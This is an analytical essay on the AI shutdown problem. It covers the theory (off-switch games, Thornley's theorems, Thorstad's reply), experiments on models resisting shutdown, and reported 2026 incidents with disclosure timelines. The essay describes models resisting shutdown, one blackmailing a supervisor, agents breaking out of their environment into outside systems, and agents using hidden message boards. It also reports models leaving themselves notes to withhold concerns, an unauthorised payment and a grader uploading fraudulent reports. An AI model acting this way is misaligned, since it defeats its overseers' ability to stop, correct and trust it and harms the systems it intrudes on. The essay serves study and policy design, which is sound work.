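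*Corrigibility* (2015) called the problem of designing an agent that won't resist shutdown wide open, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes it as unsolved. The 2026 paper attributes a more hopeful view to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this view, training that rewards deference and penalises shutdown-avoidance may push an agent towards corrigibility, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, and an agent that is nearly corrigible may tend to correct its remaining errors. No result so far shows whether this view is right.

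### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only goal is the human's good, but which is unsure what she values. The robot can act immediately without asking her, propose the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone because it learns from her decision whether the action is good.

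Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting for her decision is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. Acting without her approval is worth 4, so the robot does better by bypassing her when *e* is greater than one third.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people err less when more is at stake. With a moderate amount of error in their formula, the human wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, and the robot still defers.

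The robot's confidence makes a large difference. The table uses the same payoffs and constant error rate, and varies only how likely the robot thinks the action is to be good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot bypasses the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

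A tired duty manager at a port could easily make mistakes more than 2% of the time.

A robot should sometimes bypass human control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The danger is that a robot may be confident that it should bypass human control and be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which errors in the programmed reward remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning about people's preferences, or might not be certain to learn the right ones. Designers could make the robot less sure of itself, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is also less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to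 it.

Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough to ensure that a machine lets itself be switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and a machine that each know something the other doesn't. In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1 is worth +3 on version 1 and −1 on version 2, where it fails harmlessly. Code for version 2 is worth +5 on version 2 and −5 on version 1, which it crashes.

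If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes only on version 2, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the highest of any policy. The assistant therefore bypasses the human some of the time, even though both have the same aim and neither is irrational.

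The assistant would not need to bypass the human if it could tell her everything it had seen, because she could then make every decision herself. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, though not all of it, makes the assistant defer less. In this model, better information for supervisors never makes the best achievable result worse, but a monitoring agreement that provided it would not necessarily make agents more obedient.

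### Thornley's theorem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) drops the assumption that the agent is trying to serve anyone. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper is concerned with agents that could interfere with shutdown. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is not one of them, because it does not represent the fact that people can turn it off and has no means of stopping them.

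In the setting of his First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to make a press less likely, or try to make one more likely. The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions, which in plain words are these:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't mind, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
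- It is indifferent when probability moves between outcomes that it ranks as equal.
- Its rankings are consistent, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers that outcome. Suppose a research agent expects to discover 100 facts if it keeps running and 20 if someone presses the button. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing and 10% if it interferes. It can expect 60 facts if it does nothing and 92 if it interferes, so it interferes, even though none of the six conditions mentions survival.

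The First Theorem leaves open whether agents will have a preference about the button, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful ones often will. He imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts when the runs are equally long. If the agent's rankings are consistent and it can rank any two options, it can be indifferent between the short run and the long run in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In at least 30 pairs, it prefers one run to the other, and the button determines which it gets.

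The First Theorem assumes that tampering takes no resources, but a real agent would have to spend time and computing power on it. The Third Theorem shows that patient agents are sometimes willing to make sacrifices to tamper. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. An agent's usefulness for long tasks also depends largely on its patience.

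A developer can be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button only if they are sure that it fails to meet at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley doubts that the natural approach, training the agent to dislike tampering, could give much assurance. Developers can reward the agent for leaving the button alone in every situation they think of and still not know whether it has learned to avoid tampering in general or only the specific methods covered in training. In the second case, it might build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

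Thornley is exploring another way to avoid shutdown failures by training agents that leave some pairs of options unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the uncertainty of the off-switch game.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that people have drawn too much from these arguments. He focuses on the claim that matters most for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The claim is that it is hard to design a competent agent that, when its actions would otherwise lead to such a disaster, would shut down on request and would not try to prevent the request. Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown this to be hard, though he doesn't claim that it is easy.

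His objection to instrumental convergence is that an agent may have many goals. Staying on may help an agent finish its work, but if it also gives weight to what people ask of it, it has a reason not to resist them. Predicting what it will do requires knowing all its goals and how it balances them. Arguments that an agent would cause a catastrophe need even stronger premises, because a catastrophe would ruin most goals, such as moving containers through a port.

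Against Thornley, Thorstad distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would like to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent could behave similarly for two reasons. First, the request is evidence that carrying on might be dangerous. Second, an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and tampering, so it violates Thornley's third condition. Thornley argues that agents that always do what people want are hard to make. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of this without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

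This is a good reply when someone makes a clear request and the agent takes it seriously, but it is less convincing about what happens before the request. Quay might set up spare copies of itself on other servers so that the ports never lose service. It would then be harder to stop when somebody did ask, even though it had not disobeyed anyone. The reply also depends on the agent's trust in whoever is asking. As the off-switch game shows, a request from someone who often makes mistakes is weak evidence that the agent should shut down, especially if the agent is already confident.

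Thorstad's case is stronger against a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, most of these functions may favour staying on. Thorstad objects that, under this assumption, an agent trained not to steal garden snakes would not know whether to steal an albino one. Today's models generalise to new cases much better than that. He also considers experiments on shutdown resistance too limited to settle whether it would lead to catastrophe.

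Thorstad's last point is that training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs can make them much less effective. Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, trained agents this way on a small grid, where they collected coins and could press a button that made the game last longer. The agents learned to choose more or less at random between the available lengths, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they got. But if a short game yields one coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that picks at random averages about 50, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. Thorstad notes that this loss has no upper limit, and he wants better evidence of the danger before anyone adopts this training.

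The cost is also an argument for an agreement, because under a common rule no company or country would have to bear it alone.

### How much of this monitoring needs

Thorstad suggests that his conclusions may make projects to reduce existential risk less attractive to policymakers. He seems right about the most restrictive projects, such as the ban that Cohen and his colleagues want on long-term planning agents. Monitoring is much less burdensome, so a smaller risk can justify it.

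Inspecting an agent can be worthwhile at a much lower risk of resistance to shutdown than delaying its release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspection costs 1 unit, that releasing an agent which resists shutdown does 1,000 units of damage, and that inspection prevents half of such releases. Inspection is then worthwhile if the chance of resistance is above 0.2%. If holding the agent back for a year without inspecting it costs 100 units, the hold is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%, even if it prevents all the damage. If doubts about the theory lowered an estimate of the chance from 20% to 2%, inspection would still be worthwhile but an automatic hold would not.

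A large enough imagined loss can justify any precaution against any danger, so this kind of reasoning is easy to abuse, and Thorstad's demand for better premises is a useful check. The theory shows that an AI can resist shutdown without malice or a programmed survival instinct, and that the known remedies have drawbacks or gaps. Resistance is therefore a serious possibility, but the theory doesn't establish how likely it is.

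Monitoring can also guard against harms short of extinction. An agent that locked a port's staff out for two days would do serious damage, and Thorstad's point that catastrophes frustrate an agent's own goals would not apply, since the containers would keep moving. The other two sources of the shutdown problem, copies that nobody can recall and users who cannot cope without an agent, are dangerous whatever the agent prefers, so his objections do not address them.

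The theory also helps somewhat in deciding what to test. Besides interrupting Quay in the middle of a job, testers could watch what it does when it learns of a shutdown that nobody has yet ordered. They could have a supervisor with a record of bad decisions give the order, or check whether the software that Quay writes can itself be stopped. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, also propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that such a system could aid monitoring by acting as a trip wire for dangerous abilities. Soares and colleagues would worry about how it might persuade people to press the shutdown button, but Goldstein and Robinson think they can overcome this problem.

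No set of tests covers every situation, so it would be unwise for an agreement to rely on an agent's willingness to stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares this to railways, where physics determines how long a train takes to brake. Rules can't shorten that time, but they can limit the train's speed. For an agent like Quay, the equivalent would be limits on the accounts, servers and machinery it can reach, enforced by systems it doesn't control.

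## Experiments on whether AI models accept shutdown

Most experiments on shutdown interrupt a language model partway through a task and record whether it stops. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues released the best-known one in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. In June 2026, Thorstad called it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Other researchers have since tested newer models on a wider range of tasks.

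### Interrupted maths problems

Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the current task, the model still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

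Thorstad finds little in the study to support fears of catastrophe. The models could not have done significant harm, the study used a single task, and only one of the thirteen models still had a serious problem when given clear instructions. He is right that behaviour on maths problems is weak evidence about disasters. But operators often forget to mention shutdown or word the instruction badly, and the first set of rates shows how three leading models behaved with no instruction about it.

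Palisade Research, which ran the experiment, reported a similar result with a robot in February 2026. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not end it.

In another experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude 4 tried to blackmail the supervisor into cancelling the plan. The experiment tested whether a model would interfere before anyone ordered it to stop.

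### A drive to continue, or confusion

There are two main explanations for the maths results. One is that training had given the models a strong tendency to finish tasks, and they treated the shutdown as another obstacle. This would be a small case of instrumental convergence, since a model has to keep running to finish the problems. The other is that the models could not determine which instruction mattered more to the user, because they were told to solve all the problems but also warned that they would shut down before the end.

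Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested the second explanation in 2025. They clarified the request by telling three models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, and resistance disappeared. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when the researchers said they would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more. However, the three models did not include Grok 4, which had been the hardest to stop.

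Both teams attribute the behaviour mainly to a tendency to finish tasks, not to a general wish to survive. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because a clear instruction might outweigh that tendency without removing it. Somebody would then have to foresee each new situation and write an instruction for it. Still, a model that stops because of one sentence in its instructions is much easier to manage than a model with a goal of its own that no instruction can override.

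If the model resisted shutdown only because it was confused, the developer could improve the instructions and repeat the test. If it kept resisting under clear instructions, the developer would have to retrain it or find a way to stop it without its cooperation.

### Shutdown tests on newer models

A model also has reason to doubt an order to stop, because the order might come from a stranger trying to sabotage its work. For *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, took recordings of AI agents working on software, cut each one short, inserted an order to stop, and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to verify that the order came from the authorised operator.

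*ShutdownMod* tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six versions of the order at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and in 1.4% on recorded sessions between human developers and coding agents. These rates are far lower than those in the 2025 experiment, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable because the models in *ShutdownMod* couldn't tamper with the shutdown mechanism.

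Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In other tests, they planted fake stop orders in files and database results that the models read as they worked. An agent should ignore these orders, since anybody could have written them. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without signature check | Stopped for a planted order |
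|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The signature check made a large difference for most models. Fable 5 failed to comply almost a quarter of the time without the check and never with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine orders with or without the check, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones. If an agreement rewarded developers only for low resistance, they might build agents that anyone could switch off. A criminal could then halt a port that used Quay by hiding a sentence in a cargo list. A shutdown test should therefore measure how often a model resists genuine orders and how often it obeys fake ones.

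Some models carried on after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. These cases made up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. The wording of the order also mattered. In the developer sessions, Qwen failed to comply with a simple "stop now" 18.2% of the time, while all the models together failed 0.3% of the time when the order said the task had been cancelled.

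The models' stated reasons offer some support for both explanations of the earlier results. In about 26% of failures in the developer sessions, the model said the task had priority. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake. Kimi treated a warning that it had nearly used up its budget as a reason to hurry, even though the warning included an order to stop. But a stated reason may not be the real cause, and in over half of the SWE-bench failures the model gave no reason.

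On the two benchmarks, models that failed usually carried on with the task without openly refusing, so an evaluator who counted only open refusals would have missed most of the failures.

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted shutdown in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI published the tests in November. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, though Concordia says the company did not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia stresses that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests and not in live use. Biyani and colleagues measured much lower rates for the same model, between 1.7% and 16%, depending on the tasks and on whether it could check signatures. A treaty that set a maximum rate of resistance would have to specify the test in detail, or a developer could choose the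 test that gave the lowest rate.

Researchers have also studied whether models protect each other. According to Fortune (2026), a University of California team found that models acted to keep other models from being shut down, and suggested that they might have learned this from human behaviour in their training data. Researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford assigned AI agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news report that relies on the German newspaper Bild. This is weak sourcing for such a striking figure, but if the figure is correct, inspectors should be careful about using one AI system to shut down another.

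### Related tests in system cards

Developers publish safety reports called system cards with their new models. An inspector would naturally look there for shutdown results, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on shutdown. An agreement would probably have to require a specific shutdown test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether models accept a refusal, a skill similar to accepting shutdown. In one test, a second model blocked an action as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the work environment, the rates were 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures does not prove that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

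Like Schlatter and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that clearer instructions removed most, but not quite all, of GPT-6 Astra's bad behaviour. The institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they explicitly put it off limits, the model did so in 2 of 500.

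### Models that recognise a test

GPT-6 Astra often considered that these exercises might be simulated. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions. If the model attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, although evaluators usually worry that it will make a model look better.

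Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. At maximum reasoning effort, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to whether a model recognises a test, because the model can do so without mentioning it.

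Developers can try to suppress this recognition inside the model. Anthropic found that doing so modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Like Boddy and Joseph's probes, the method requires access to the model's internals, so foreign inspectors might not be able to use it.

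Realistic tests need less access. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models read the transcripts and estimate how likely each was to be a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 or higher for both benchmarks and 0.79 for the developer sessions, about the same as for transcripts of real use (0.81). This suggests that recorded work makes a better test than a standard benchmark, though it doesn't show what the tested models themselves recognised. Inspectors could choose recent sessions at random from a developer's records, which would make it hard for the developer to train a model on the test in advance.

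### What an evaluator could conclude

If a treaty required an agent to pass a shutdown test before deployment, a failure would be fairly good grounds for delaying deployment. If an agent ignores a verified shutdown order while running with the same tools and instructions that customers will use, the developer has something to fix, whatever the cause. Evaluators would need new material for each retest, because otherwise a developer could keep adjusting the agent until it passed the original test.

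A pass is harder to interpret. Four of the seven models in *ShutdownMod* each had no failures in 3,000 tests on the developer sessions. If the tests had been independent, an evaluator could be 95% confident that a model's true failure rate in similar conditions was below about 0.1%. But the tests all came from the same 50 sessions. If failure depended entirely on the session, the evaluator could rule out only rates above about 6%.

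Even a very low failure rate could be a problem for an agent with many copies. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on Terminal-Bench was 0.3%. If 500 copies each had an independent 0.3% chance of ignoring an order, the chance that at least one ignored it would be 78%. A second order might stop the remaining copies, but *ShutdownMod* did not test repeated orders. A model also passed the test by choosing the option to stop, and *ShutdownMod* did not check whether anything shut down.

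The test also begins only when the shutdown order arrives, so Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score. They tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and a model that had learned a harmful goal in training might behave differently. All the tasks involved software, so the experiments don't show how the same models would respond while running cranes or paying suppliers.

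A pass should therefore apply only to a particular version of an agent, with its instructions and tools. The instructions matter, since changing their wording cut Grok 4's resistance to shutdown from 67% to 2%. A company that keeps an agent on its own servers can keep the right wording in place. Any port using an open-weight agent such as Bollard can delete that wording, so evaluators should also test the agent without it.

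## Incidents and disclosure among deployed AI agents

An inspector running shutdown tests on the agents that companies already sell would have little published evidence to build on. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as guardrails, safety test results and known incidents, about each of the 30 agents in their index. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The index leaves out agents that companies use only internally, and several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began with such agents.

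### What developers publish about their agents

Only four of the 30 agents in the index had their own safety reports: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many developers report only on the underlying model. Staufer argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that this misses behaviour that comes from an agent's tools, memory and planning. The team found no information about outside testing for 23 of the agents.

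The findings on emergency stops are a little better. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could run autonomously but had no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily step in between giving the task and getting the result.

Some business platforms only let the customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A port with one faulty agent and nine working ones might hesitate to do either.

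It also helps to know when to shut an agent down. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but an agent triggered by a change to a customer record can run in the background without approval, so there may be nobody watching when something goes wrong.

Outsiders have even less information. Only seven agents published stable identifiers that a website could use to verify who was visiting, and six presented themselves as ordinary human visitors. If one of those six attacked a website, the site's owner might not know which company to contact.

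According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, these figures are based on public information up to the end of 2025, and the researchers did not test the agents. An agent may therefore have a stop button that no public document mentions. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A fault in one of those models could spread to many products, but this concentration is encouraging for a monitoring agreement because the three companies could watch many agents at once and stop most of them by cutting off access to the models.

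### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents were trying to solve the test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

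In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal server that was only meant to supply them with software. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using the server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. Staff then discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with new restrictions. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

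The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents they were.

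OpenAI did not know of its own role either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, another alert went off inside OpenAI, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

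The long delay in this case came before anyone tried to stop the agents. Staff had seen warning signs on at least three occasions, and the one time they stepped in, they fixed the server and restarted the tests. According to the report, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. Laboratory shutdown tests would not reveal this kind of failure, because those tests begin when somebody gives the order to shut down.

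Stopping everything also took longer than stopping the test. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. As Osogami warned, one agent can continue what another started. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. All of this happened on computers that OpenAI controlled. The seller of an agent like Bollard, which runs on customers' machines, would be unlikely to do better.

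### Australia's Medicare portal

A second breach happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face but took much longer to become public. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or kept a way to regain access.

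OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, using an address where the public can report security problems. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

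By 24 September, the government had made the breach public. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. According to the article's headline, the breach may have extended to three other government systems.

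Albanese had good reason to blame OpenAI, which took at least four weeks to notify Australia after recording the breach, but some of the delay was on the Australian side. A treaty that required companies to warn foreign governments would also have to require each government to run a contact point that someone monitors at night and at weekends, with a list of whom to call next.

### OpenAI's nineteen cases

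OpenAI began publishing such cases regularly only in September, after outsiders had found one first. Its agents had used a German wiki as a message board, much as they had used the internal server. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, with an established disclosure procedure. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw the wiki case as another example of misalignment that it had already described in its research. Misalignment here means that a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

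On 16 September, OpenAI published six cases along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, an unreleased version of its Astra model left itself notes to feel no obligation to be subservient to users. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes not to mention certain concerns unless asked. Both cases would matter to a monitoring agreement because inspectors rely partly on a model's written reasoning and reports.

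By mid-October, the list of incidents had grown to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. One internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. The AI system that graded the task did not consistently flag this as a problem, and it marked some of the answers correct. Training can make this behaviour more common if the grader rewards models for succeeding this way.

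In another case, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment to finish a task. OpenAI found out in September.

The latest case on the list is from 6 October, when an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI published the case within ten days, which may mean that the company has become faster, but it is too early to tell. A list published in October would miss any September or October events that take three months to find, as some earlier ones did. The cluster of cases in May and June may likewise reflect where OpenAI looked, or which models it was training at the time.

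Nobody can calculate from these cases how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and a single case can cover many events. The notes about subservience, for example, appeared 27 times. Dividing 19 cases by the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed therefore wouldn't show how rare such events are. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher called the 27 appearances relatively infrequent, but judging that requires the number of runs in which the notes could have appeared.

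The list also omits any cases that OpenAI missed or chose not to disclose. As Forlini notes, the framework is voluntary, so the company can withhold whatever it wants. A developer that publishes nothing will look safer than one that publishes 19 cases, so an agreement that judged companies by their reported incidents would reward them for not reporting.

### Which delays a deadline would shorten

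OpenAI said in September that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had already signed one, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. After becoming aware of an incident, developers have five days under the code to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, and the public does not see them.

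The table sets out the three cases for which the dates are clearest.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Cryptocurrency wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 to 13 July | 19 June | 26 June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July | By 12 August | September |
| Activity stopped | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | Before OpenAI noticed | Before OpenAI noticed |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | By 24 September | Mid-October |
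| Event to detection | 8 days | Up to 54 days | 67 to 96 days |
| Detection to disclosure by OpenAI or the government | 2 days | About 43 days | About 2 to 6 weeks |

A five-day deadline would have made the clearest difference in the Medicare case. If OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, its report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But under the European code, the report would have gone to European authorities, and Australia would have seen it only if they passed it on.

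How the wallet incident is classified depends largely on definitions, because a small unauthorised payment might not count as a serious breach or as serious harm. The wiki posts are even harder to classify, and The Next Web concedes that they fit none of the code's categories cleanly. An agreement about agents that are hard to stop would probably need a separate category for agents that get out of the environment their developer put them in, whether or not they do any damage.

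Whether a five-day reporting deadline would have helped in the Hugging Face breach depends partly on when the clock started. If it started on 19 July, the deadline would probably have changed nothing, because OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of the alert. But staff knew by 5 July that someone had administrator-level control of the internal server. Counting from then, a report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Counting from the alert of 27 June, it would have been due on 2 July. It is doubtful whether the code would have treated a compromise of OpenAI's own server as a serious breach, and an official with one day's notice might not have done anything useful. Still, the agreement would have to say whose knowledge starts the clock. If it starts only when senior managers understand what has happened, a company that passes bad news upward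 slowly gets more time.

The longest delays came before OpenAI noticed anything, so no reporting deadline would have shortened them. A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through old records, and a company that never did so would have had nothing to report. Negotiators could address this by adding a deadline for checking for incidents. For example, developers might have to keep the logs of every agent with access to outside systems and review them within a week.

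### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face breach. It now uses AI monitors to review its agents' reasoning and actions during training, testing and some internal work, and it aims to extend this monitoring to all work in which a model has tools. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

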